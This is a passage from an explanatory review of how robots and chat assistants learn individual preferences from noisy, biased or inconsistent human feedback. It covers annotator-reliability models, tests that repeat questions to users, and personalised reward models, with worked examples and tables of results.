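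To choose between such explanations, the robot needs beliefs about what people want or how sensibly they act that it can't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, but someone who always chooses the worst option also fits this assumption. That explanation can be ruled out by also assuming either that the person is close to a perfect planner or that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. The standard noisy-rational model makes an assumption of the first kind when it requires β to be positive, and calibration relies on the second.

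### Learning and correcting a bias

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn how a person plans without being told what kind of bias to look for. They took a neural network designed to imitate planning and trained it on tasks with known rewards until it predicted the person's moves. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the estimated reward for each new task until the predicted moves matched the person's actual ones.

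The experiment simulated people with programs that navigated a grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations or took detours to avoid them, and others were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Learning the planner could produce better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. A second version needed no known rewards and started by assuming that the person was close to a perfect planner. It worked better across different kinds of people but had the same problem. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems should combine learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

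They also concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. An owner who ignores a spill an hour from now may still plan her pension decades ahead, so calibration tasks have to be close to the task that matters.

A more direct remedy is to correct the feedback itself. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) introduces MIND MELD, a method for robots that act while a person indicates what they should have done. The system learns how each person's feedback differs from the correct feedback and summarises the difference in a few numbers, called an embedding. It then uses the embedding to predict the correct feedback from what that person gives later. For example, if the owner always leaves 5 cm less space around the laptop than a calibration task requires, the robot can add 5 cm to what she shows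 it. A fitted β would only make the robot give her demonstrations less weight.

Schrum and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic task and with real people, and report that it improved people's corrective answers by 63%. Ghosal and colleagues cite later driving-simulator work by Schrum's group as evidence that this kind of calibration can work with real users.

The method requires consistent errors and right answers to compare them with. A driving task may have a best way to steer, but no outside standard determines how close to the laptop the owner should want her mug. If the designer treats the average person's preferred distance as correct, the system will remove the owner's personal taste along with her mistakes. Calibration avoids this only if it gives her a target distance.

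### Lowering β for suspicious answers

Calibration is hard to arrange for a chat assistant, whose users ask about everything. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead have a second language model judge each answer and give a lower β to those that look biased:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. θ is the threshold around which β falls as D rises, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a D of 0.3 gave a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gave a β of 0.05. In practice, these settings either keep or discard most answers.

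The experiments used questions designed to trigger known biases. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues turned such questions into pairs of one right and one biased answer, and simulated people who chose the biased answer in a fixed share of cases. They trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to train language models. The table shows the share of about 2,900 test questions that these language models answered correctly.

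| Share of biased choices in training | Fixed β of 1 | Separate β for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model scored 42.4% before this training. When three in four choices were biased, lower fixed values of β did no better than 1, because they weakened the right answers as much as the wrong ones and the majority still prevailed. In the smaller experiment, with only 21 test questions, lowering β for every answer to a tricky question also failed. The method worked only when β depended on the answer the person chose.

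These gains came from the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per type to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. On a separate set of questions, it then identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time across all types. Using the judge's choices alone, without the simulated people, might therefore have done better than the 67.6% in the table. The experiment shows that a judge can keep biased answers from ruining a reward model, but it gives little evidence that the system learned anything from people beyond what the judge already provided.

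This remedy would not help the coffee drinker much. It discards biased answers and learns from the rest, but she underrates later harm every time, so no answers would remain to show how much she minds a spill. The judge would also need to know that choosing the short path is a mistake for her, since another owner might really prefer quick coffee despite the risk. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They defend it only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally.

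### Answers without a settled preference

All these methods assume that a person has a preference, even if errors obscure it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers reflect no such preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often give nearly unrelated answers. Many have no opinion and answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

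Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these *non-attitudes* from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A constructed preference still carries some information. If someone prefers a cautious answer in 75% of contexts, a system can reasonably learn a weak preference for caution. Other answers reflect a flaw in the question, for instance when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind.

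They propose several tests:

- Ask the same question again in a later session. Unrelated answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Ask an equivalent question in different words. A changed answer suggests a constructed preference.
- Change the order of the options. Someone who keeps choosing the first one is probably not comparing them.
- Ask several questions about the same quality, such as helpfulness, to find out whether people understand it differently.

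In PRISM and PluriHarms, another dataset of judgments by real people, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions rather than cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of whom to include therefore matters a great deal, but the people removed may still have had preferences, since a careless person with firm views is also inconsistent.

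Repeating questions also takes a lot of effort from a single user. If she has no preference, she will give the same answer twice for about half of the repeated pairs. If she has a β of 1 and the options differ by 1, she will do so for 61% of them. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take about 130 repeated pairs, or about eight if her β were 3. A "no preference" button, like the "don't know" option in surveys, would take much less effort, but she has to be willing to use it.

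A consistent bias passes the repetition test, because the coffee drinker will underrate later harm next month just as she does today. Changing how the choice is presented is more likely to expose her bias. The robot could show her the same two paths again, but let the clip of the short one run until someone knocks the mug over, and add a caption giving the chance of this happening. If she now switches to the wide path, her earlier answers probably understated how much she minds a spill. The switch isn't proof, because seeing a vivid accident might make her overrate the risk.

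## Telling an unreliable user from one who disagrees

Asking a user the same question twice shows whether her answers are consistent. A system with many users can also count how often her answers match other people's. This takes no extra effort if several people have already judged the same pairs, as in some datasets that developers use to train chat assistants. But it treats everyone who disagrees with the majority as mistaken, when some of them may simply want something different.

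### Scoring people by agreement

Most methods of this kind go back to one that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. If a system knew the right answers, it could easily score each person. If it knew the scores, it could work out the right answers by giving reliable people more say. The Dawid–Skene method starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
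2. Score each person by how often they gave the guessed answer.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to people with high scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses and scores stop changing.

Suppose five people compare two answers from a chat assistant. Two of them, who are right 90% of the time, pick answer A. The other three, who are right 60% of the time, pick B. Each vote from the first two multiplies the odds for A by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each vote from the others divides them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The odds for A are then 81/3.4, or about 24 to 1, even though three of the five picked B.

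The full method keeps a table for each person instead of a single score. For each possible right answer, the table records how often the person gives that answer and each of the others, so it can also capture habits, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard.

### A version for language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapted this method to chat data. Their system first runs the Dawid–Skene steps with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) and discards comparisons that it judges to be ties. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight in training:

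weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(s / λ))

Here s measures agreement after giving reliable people's votes more weight, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. λ sets how steeply the comparison's weight rises with agreement. Whatever the value of λ, an evenly split comparison gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one gets at most 1, so the most contested comparisons still count at least half as much as the clearest ones.

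Huang and colleagues used two datasets of human judgments about helpfulness, MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, and part of HelpSteer2, with 11,824 comparisons. They trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, SimPO and IPO, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The baseline versions weighted everyone's judgments equally. The table shows how often one of the two models, Llama 3, beat an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests for which another language model judges the answers. Llama 3 won 36.9% of the time before this training.

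| Training method | MultiPref, equal votes | MultiPref, reliability method | HelpSteer2, equal votes | HelpSteer2, reliability method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 40.0% | 41.8% |

Across both models and all the benchmark scores, the reliability method did better in 32 of 36 comparisons and slightly worse in four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gain in the table mostly offset a drop in performance from training, and the model still did worse than before training.

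The Dawid–Skene stage accounts for most of the benefit. With DPO on MultiPref, that stage alone raised Llama's score on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 45.4%, while the weights alone lowered it to 42.5%. Part of the benefit may come from removing contested comparisons, since 29% of MultiPref comparisons were ties under the Dawid–Skene stage and only 12% were under the plain vote. However, Huang and colleagues found that dropping the comparisons about which people felt least confident helped less than the full method, scoring 45.2% against 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons with the most evenly split votes would test this explanation more directly.

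The gains on HelpSteer2 are also weak evidence that the system had learned which people to trust, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues instead treated each position in the list of annotations as a person, and found that scoring habits differed between positions. In MultiPref, which does identify people, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to those who had labelled very few comparisons. A new user could get a low score for the same reason.

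### How a consistent minority loses its vote

Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a true preference. They describe it as a statistical summary of people's views, not an objectively correct answer, but their method still scores people by how closely they match it. Estimating β for several teachers with one shared reward function depends on a similar assumption.

Suppose ten users compare answers from a chat assistant. Half the comparisons test facts, on which all ten agree. The other half test length, and seven users prefer short answers while three prefer long ones. Everyone answers in line with their own view 90% of the time. The method treats the short answer as correct, so the seven score 90%. The other three score 90% on facts but 10% on length, for an average of 50%.

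Someone flipping a coin would get the same score. Because the method gives each person a single score, it gives the three users' answers no weight, even on facts, where they are as reliable as anyone. If every comparison tested length, they would score 10%, and the method would count each of their votes for a long answer as evidence that the short one was better.

Whether to treat disagreement as a mistake depends on the question. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort labelling tasks by how much the answer depends on the person labelling. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Disagreement is worth keeping when people decide whether a remark is sexist, because they draw on their own beliefs and experience. Recognising what is in a picture falls in between, because some pictures are ambiguous.

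This gives a designer a sensible first guess, but a single chat comparison often mixes these kinds of judgment, as in the PRISM example about South Africa's president. Kraus and Kroll also accept that subjective tasks contain careless answers, so a designer cannot tell from the type of task alone which disagreements to keep.

### One right answer per group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) also scores people but allows each group its own right answer. Each person's competence is the probability that they give their group's answer to a question. The rest of the time, the model treats their answers as habit, unrelated to the question. It estimates the groups' answers and everyone's competence together. In the example above, if the system had each user's group, the three users who like long answers would score 90%, like everyone else.

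Ivey and colleagues tested this on 150 simulated annotators, about 80% from one group and 20% from another. Five annotators answered each of 500 questions, which had two possible answers. The groups held opposite views on some questions. As the share of these questions rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods got the minority's view wrong more often. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers for both groups, with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

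In simulation, NUTMEG's estimates of each person's competence also had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one right answer for everyone. The simulation matched NUTMEG's assumptions, since people differed only by group and the model was given each person's group.

The method needs enough answers from each group. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five answers per question were enough to recover its view with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even fifteen answers per question were not enough. With five answers per question, nearly 60% of questions would have no answer from a 10% minority.

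Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people who had reported their gender, age, race and education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted new annotators' ratings better than classifiers trained on raw or conventionally combined labels. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest this was because differences of opinion about offensiveness did not match these demographic groups. For example, people disagreed about whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word was offensive.

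NUTMEG still treats every difference within a group as error. A user who likes long answers but belongs to a group that likes short ones is no better off than under Dawid–Skene. Giving each user her own group would not help, because the system would have nobody to compare her with.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating questions helps distinguish an unreliable user from one who disagrees. If a user disagrees with others but gives the same answer when asked again, she probably has a different view. If she contradicts herself as often as she contradicts other people, her answers give no evidence that her view differs from theirs.

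Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into an exact formula. They code a choice of one option as +1 and a choice of the other as −1, and consider the average answer each person would give over many repetitions. Someone who always picks the long answer averages +1, and someone who flips a coin averages 0. *Persistent disagreement* is the variance of these averages across people. The formula is:

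disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = persistent disagreement / 2

Each disagreement on the left is the probability that two answers to the same question differ. The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − average product)/2. For two people picked at random, the average product is the square of the overall average. For one person asked twice, it is the average of the squared personal averages. The second average product minus the first is the variance of the personal averages, so the two disagreements differ by half that variance.

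Suppose half of a group of users prefer long answers, half prefer short ones, and each user picks the length they prefer 90% of the time. The table compares this group with one whose users all choose at random.

| | Two camps | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the long answer | 50% | 50% |
| Two people disagree | 50% | 50% |
| One person disagrees with herself | 18% | 50% |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.64 | 0 |

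A person in either camp contradicts herself if she gives her usual answer and the other one, in either order, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The personal averages are +0.8 and −0.8, so their variance is 0.64. Half of that is 0.32, the difference between 50% and 18%.

With one anonymous answer per person, a system has only the first two rows, which are identical. No amount of further data of this kind can separate the two camps, who need different assistants, from the coin flippers, whose answers give no basis for personalisation. If the system can link each person's answers to many similar questions, it may find the camps, but only by assuming that the questions test the same taste.

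A "no preference" button can distinguish people who have no preference from people who answer so carelessly that their answers look random, which repeating a question cannot do. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a system that had to decide whether to average out disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. Only a system with single answers, repeated answers and a "no preference" option made all three decisions reliably. They generated the data to fit their own assumptions, so the simulation illustrates the proof but does not test it on people.

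The formula describes how a group answers one question, but repeats can also give each person a score that does not depend on anyone else. If someone contradicts herself with probability d, and answers her own way equally often on every question, then she does so with probability

(1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Repeating questions is useful in a household of two, where there is no majority. If the owner keeps choosing the wide path and her partner keeps choosing the short one, the robot can ask each of them some of its questions again. If she contradicts herself 18% of the time (d = 18%) and he does so 48% of the time, their scores are 90% and 60%. As with β, his lower score could still mean that he cares less about the path rather than that he is careless.

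Persistent disagreement need not reflect different values either. Saravanan and colleagues point out that two people may consistently interpret the instructions differently. A clearer question could then remove the disagreement, and personalising the assistant would be the wrong response.

Some reward models try to represent disagreement by predicting a typical reward for each answer and a spread around it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot determine both, for the same reason that they cannot separate β from the reward. The researchers fix the scale by adding labels that sort answers into three levels of quality. Even with these labels, a wide spread may come from different tastes or from careless voting, and the model does not identify which.

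### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied disagreement among specialists. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples.

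Agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Agreement was lowest on *boundaries*, meaning how clearly an answer explained the limits of an AI system. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

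One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while another gave an average of 3.8. In interviews afterwards, the stricter one reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. The more lenient one accepted any answer that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different but coherent clinical philosophies. One put safety first, one cared most about whether the user would seek help, and one emphasised cultural context. An average of their ratings would match none of these views. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before rating, and that developers treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review.

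The evidence that the psychiatrists held different views is strong for boundaries, where one psychiatrist's ratings averaged about 1.7 points below another's across 360 answers. Random error would not produce such a gap. On six of the other seven qualities, the gaps between the highest and lowest average ratings were much smaller, from 0.4 to 0.7 points, so ordinary inconsistency could explain more of the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once. The interviews make the differences easier to understand, but people can also find principled reasons for ratings they gave inconsistently.

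Two of the paper's other claims are less secure. Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was highest on answers about suicide and self-harm, but in their figures it was slightly higher on answers that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points against 0.598 for suicide. They also argue that the strictest psychiatrist was consistent because this person saw the most potential for harm. That argument treats 5 as the most harmful score, but the paper describes 5 as the best score for every quality. If 5 meant the least harm, the ratings would suggest that this psychiatrist saw the least potential for harm.

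### What repeats cost and how memory misleads

A system can distinguish the two extreme cases, people split into two camps and people answering at random, by asking 20 people the same question twice, with about a 5% chance of error either way. But if people in the two camps give their camp's answer only 70% of the time, they contradict themselves 42% of the time. Distinguishing that from the 50% expected from random answers takes about 420 people.

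The formal guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues requires far more data. For the differences in their simulations and a 5% chance of error, it needs about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single answers, even for one question. The guarantee covers the worst case, and their simulations used at most 64 repeats and 512 single answers per question.

A single user's time is scarcer. If she will answer fifty questions, ten repeats take up a fifth of them. The repeats add evidence about pairs she has already judged, but none about new pairs. Ten repeats also give only a rough score. A user who answers her own way 90% of the time has a 14% chance of never contradicting herself, which would give her a perfect score. She also has a 9% chance of contradicting herself at least four times, which would put her score at 72% or lower.

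The formula assumes that only the person's underlying preference links their two answers. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose everyone answers by flipping a coin the first time, but when asked again, 64% remember their answer and repeat it, while the rest flip again. They contradict themselves 18% of the time, the same rate as the two camps, so the system would personalise its answers to preferences that nobody has.

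Repeating a question after a delay gives people time to forget their first answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chat answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. Participants could also rate two answers as about the same, so some changes may have been small shifts rather than reversals.

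Another precaution, proposed by Ghafouri and colleagues, is to swap the two options, because a user who always taps the left-hand clip would otherwise appear perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined a long delay with a reversed order and still found high consistency, although its annotators judged how similar two answers were rather than which they preferred.

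Waiting longer creates a different problem, because people can change their minds. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people judged some images again after five months. Their two sets of judgments had a correlation of 0.79, which was higher than the correlation between different people. The changes may have included both errors and new opinions.

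In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task months later. The changes in her labels were clearly not random. She cut the texts in much the same places and used much the same sequence of labels, but began the sequence one step earlier or later. A system that counted every changed label as an error would have judged her far less reliable than she was.

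## Combining one user's few answers with other people's data

Even a perfectly reliable owner will not answer enough questions to train a reward model from scratch. The robot can also use what it has learned from other owners, but they may not want what she wants, so it has to decide how much weight to give her answers relative to theirs.

### A simple weighting rule

Suppose the robot needs to learn just one number, the distance its owner wants between the mug and the laptop. Other owners want 20 cm on average. The robot asks her for a distance several times, and each answer is off by a random amount. Its best estimate is a weighted average of her mean answer and the other owners' mean, with

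weight on her own answers = nT / (nT + S)

Here n is the number of answers she has given, T is the variance of preferences between people, and S is the variance of her random errors. The formula weights each source in inverse proportion to its error variance. The mean of her n answers has an error variance of S/n, and the other owners' mean has an error variance of T as an estimate of a typical person's preference. This simplified illustration assumes that preferences and errors both follow bell curves and that the robot has the correct values of T and S.

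Suppose the standard deviation is 5 cm for people's preferred distances and 10 cm for her errors. With 5 cm as the unit of length, T is 1 and S is 4. The table shows the robot's estimate if her answers average 30 cm. In the last row, the standard deviation of her errors doubles to 20 cm, so S is 16.

| Answers | S | Weight on her answers | Estimate | Typical error, her answers alone | Typical error, weighted average |
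|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 22 cm | 10 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 25 cm | 5 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 20 | 4 | 0.83 | 28 cm | 2.2 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 22 cm | 10 cm | 4.5 cm |

If the robot ignored her answers and used the 20 cm average, its typical error would be 5 cm. If it relied on a single answer from her, the typical error would be 10 cm. With twenty answers from her, other people's data would make little difference.

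The weighted average is best for users overall but not for every user. After four answers with S = 4, it does worse than a user's answers alone if her true preference is more than 8.7 cm from the average, as it is for about one person in twelve. If the robot mistakes disagreement for noise, it will set T too low and S too high, and so pull these unusual users even harder towards the average.

The same logic applies to comparisons, although they don't give the robot a distance to average. A low β has the same effect as a large S. Liu and colleagues connect differences between users to hierarchical and random-effects models, which statisticians use for this kind of weighting.

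### Shared features, personal weights

A chat assistant has to learn far more about its user than one distance. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) models reward as a weighted sum of features, like the robot's reward model. All users share the features but have their own weights.

The method has three steps:

1. The system collects comparisons from many raters, each labelled with an anonymous rater number.
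2. It trains a language model to turn every answer into a list of features, such as 32 numbers. At the same time, it learns one list of weights per rater, so that the weighted sums predict that rater's choices.
3. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only her 32 weights to her own comparisons.

Suppose there are two features, length and caution. Answer A scores 2 on length and 1 on caution, and answer B scores 1 and 3. A user who weights length at −1 and caution at 0.5 gives A a reward of −1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, so she picks B with probability 0.88. A user with weights of 1 and −0.5 picks B with probability 0.12. The learned features may not match anything people could name, because the raters only compare answers.

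With the features frozen, fitting a new user is an ordinary logistic regression. The system has few numbers to estimate and won't get stuck on a poor solution.

### More raters or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues also calculate how far a model's average error on its training data can differ from its average error over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference for any given model is at most

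(1 / 3m) × (g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B)))

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of answers from each, and g is ln(2/δ). Errors run from 0 to 1. W is the average variance of the error within one rater's answers, and B is the variance of the average error between raters. More answers from each rater reduce only the part that comes from W. Only more raters can reduce the part that comes from B.

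The table shows the limit for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 5%.

| Raters | Answers from each | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

For a fixed number of answers, the limit is lowest if every answer comes from a different rater. Barreto and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible. It also wouldn't suit their method, which cannot fit 32 weights to a single answer. To apply the formula to a model that adapts to each person, they assume the system can collect extra answers from that person to fit her weights, and they don't count these towards n. In practice, a developer should look for more raters once each one gives enough answers to fit the weights.

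If everyone wants the same thing, a personalised model has no advantage and may need more data than an ordinary one to reach the same accuracy.

### Tests on new users

Barreto and colleagues used simulated users to test reward features on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 pairs of chat answers. They computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and its share of words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, so there were 8,192 possible users. The system did not receive these properties. It learned its own features from the choices of 60 raters, then predicted the choices of 500 new users.

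| Answers from each new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model, which treated all users alike, got 62.6% right, so personalisation made predictions worse for users who gave five answers or fewer. The weighting rule may explain this, because it fits a new user's weights to her answers alone. A designer could start from the average rater's weights and adjust them as the user answers, much as in *One Adapts to Any*.

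The simulated users never made mistakes, so real users would probably have to give more answers to reach the same accuracy.

With ten answers per user, refitting only the last layer of the ordinary reward model gave 62.9%, hardly better than not adapting it. The shared features helped only if the system had distinguished between raters when learning them. Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a user's choices to two general language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and their predictions were no better than chance. This is weak evidence against learning from examples in the prompt, because both models are old and a preference for adverbs has little to do with what people usually want from an answer.

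In a second test, existing reward models trained on human feedback stood in for users. With 50 answers from each new "user", reward features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model represents the average taste of a group. Barreto and colleagues mention that Shenfeld and others, who independently proposed the same design, ran a small experiment with human users.

### Sorting users into groups

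A system can also assume that users fall into a few groups. Much like Dawid–Skene, clustering methods alternate between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best predicts her answers and refitting each group's reward model to its members' answers. A new user only has to answer enough questions for the system to place her in a group. Barreto and colleagues describe a related method by Chakraborty and others, which fits a mixture of preference models but then trains a single assistant as a fair compromise between them.

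Clustering works best when users fall into a few distinct groups and answer consistently. Suppose one group likes short answers, the other likes long ones, and each user's choices match their taste 90% of the time. After three questions about length, the system will place about 3% of users in the wrong group. If choices match taste only 70% of the time, it will misplace about 22% of users and give them the opposite of what they want. A system that tracked its uncertainty could instead stay close to the average preference until it had more answers.

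Grouping users also fails when their tastes vary independently. A user may share one group's taste in length and another's taste in tone, and a handful of groups cannot cover 8,192 combinations. Chen and others model each user as a blend of several typical users, which helps with people whose tastes fall between those of the typical users but not with people outside that range. If the typical users want the mug 10 cm and 30 cm from the laptop, no blend of them can represent someone who wants it 40 cm away.

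### Inferring a hidden type

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid fixed groups. They describe a user's type by a short list of numbers, z, which the system infers from a few of her comparisons. One network, the encoder, reads these comparisons and produces a bell-shaped distribution over z. A second network takes an answer together with z and gives the reward. The system trains both to maximise

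accuracy in predicting her choices − penalty for moving z away from a standard bell curve

The penalty has a similar effect to the weight on other people's data, because it keeps z near its default when her answers reveal little. For a new user, the system runs the encoder without further training. It can also pick the questions with the highest information gain about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

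The robot tasks included putting a box or a bowl where a simulated user wanted it. An ordinary reward model averaged the users' goals, and in a maze this sent the robot to a place none of them had chosen. Variational preference learning mostly found the right goal.

In the language tests, one simulated user preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. On pairs where they disagreed, variational preference learning predicted 74.8% of choices correctly with GPT-2, an early language model, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary reward model. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Barreto and colleagues point out that these tests used the same users as the training, so they don't show that the method can adapt to a new kind of person. In a close imitation of the four-user test, reward features predicted 61.6% of choices correctly.

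The method can fail without any obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the reward network sometimes learns to ignore z, so every user gets the same reward model. They suggest this happens because noisy feedback on complex text makes z hard to learn, and because the reward network can already predict many choices from the text alone.

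To detect this failure, Kim and Kim reverse all of a user's choices and run the encoder again. A working encoder should give a very different result, because the reversed choices represent someone who disagrees with the user about everything. In a toy dataset about pets, the means of z changed sign when the encoder used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but stayed the same with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the helpfulness and honesty data, users of different types merged into a single cluster. Poddar and colleagues had found separate clusters for the two types with GPT-2, so the failure seems to depend on the model and the training.

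Kim and Kim's remedy trains the encoder to give opposite means for a user and her reversed copy. It also lets z affect the reward less when the user's preferences are uncertain, much as the weighting rule would. Kim and Kim report fewer failures and better predictions. Developers could use the reversal test with any method that encodes a user's comparisons, without collecting extra answers.

### When other people's data help

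*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight approaches on three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposing preferences, such as simple or expert answers. TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the study used choices from the five people who had made the most. In Personal-LLM, eight reward models act as users. The table shows the percentage of choices that four of the approaches predicted correctly, with 1,000 training comparisons and with the largest number tested.

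| Approach | P-SOUPS, 1,000 | P-SOUPS, 50,000 | TL;DR, 1,000 | TL;DR, 35,000 | Personal-LLM, 1,000 | Personal-LLM, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 50 | 49 | 59 | 64 | 68 | 74 |
| Separate model per user | 74 | 80 | 56 | 62 | 74 | 86 |
| Shared model with a learned code per user | 55 | 86 | 57 | 68 | 74 | 88 |
| Variational preference learning | 57 | 62 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 74 |

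With 1,000 comparisons, the results fit the weighting rule. Users in P-SOUPS disagree about almost everything, so T is large and other people's data mostly make a user's model worse. A separate model per user did best by far. Users in TL;DR mostly agree, so T is small, and separate models did worse than one model for everyone. With the most data, the shared model with a code for each user did best on all three datasets.

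Variational preference learning did no better than the single model on Personal-LLM. Broken down by user, accuracy was identical for all eight, as one would expect if the reward network ignored z.

High average accuracy can hide poor results for unusual users. One user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, the shared model with user codes 57%, and the user's own separate model 71%.

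Dong and colleagues also tested adaptation to new users in Personal-LLM. The next table shows the percentage of correct predictions with 30 and 300 comparisons from each new user.

| Approach | 30 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, unchanged | 74 | 74 |
| The most similar existing user's model | 73 | 75 |
| One model for everyone, trained further on the new user | 71 | 72 |
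| Group preference optimisation | 83 | 85 |

Borrowing the most similar user's model is like clustering with one person per group, and it brought no real improvement. Training the borrowed model further on the new user's answers made its predictions slightly worse. Group preference optimisation trains a small network on many users to predict a person's choices from a few earlier ones. With 300 comparisons, it scored 85%, the same as separate models trained on the full data. But it scored only about 50% on the known users in P-SOUPS, so it may not work for people who disagree strongly. For an owner who will answer fifty questions, even 30 comparisons would use up most of them.

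### What personalisation costs

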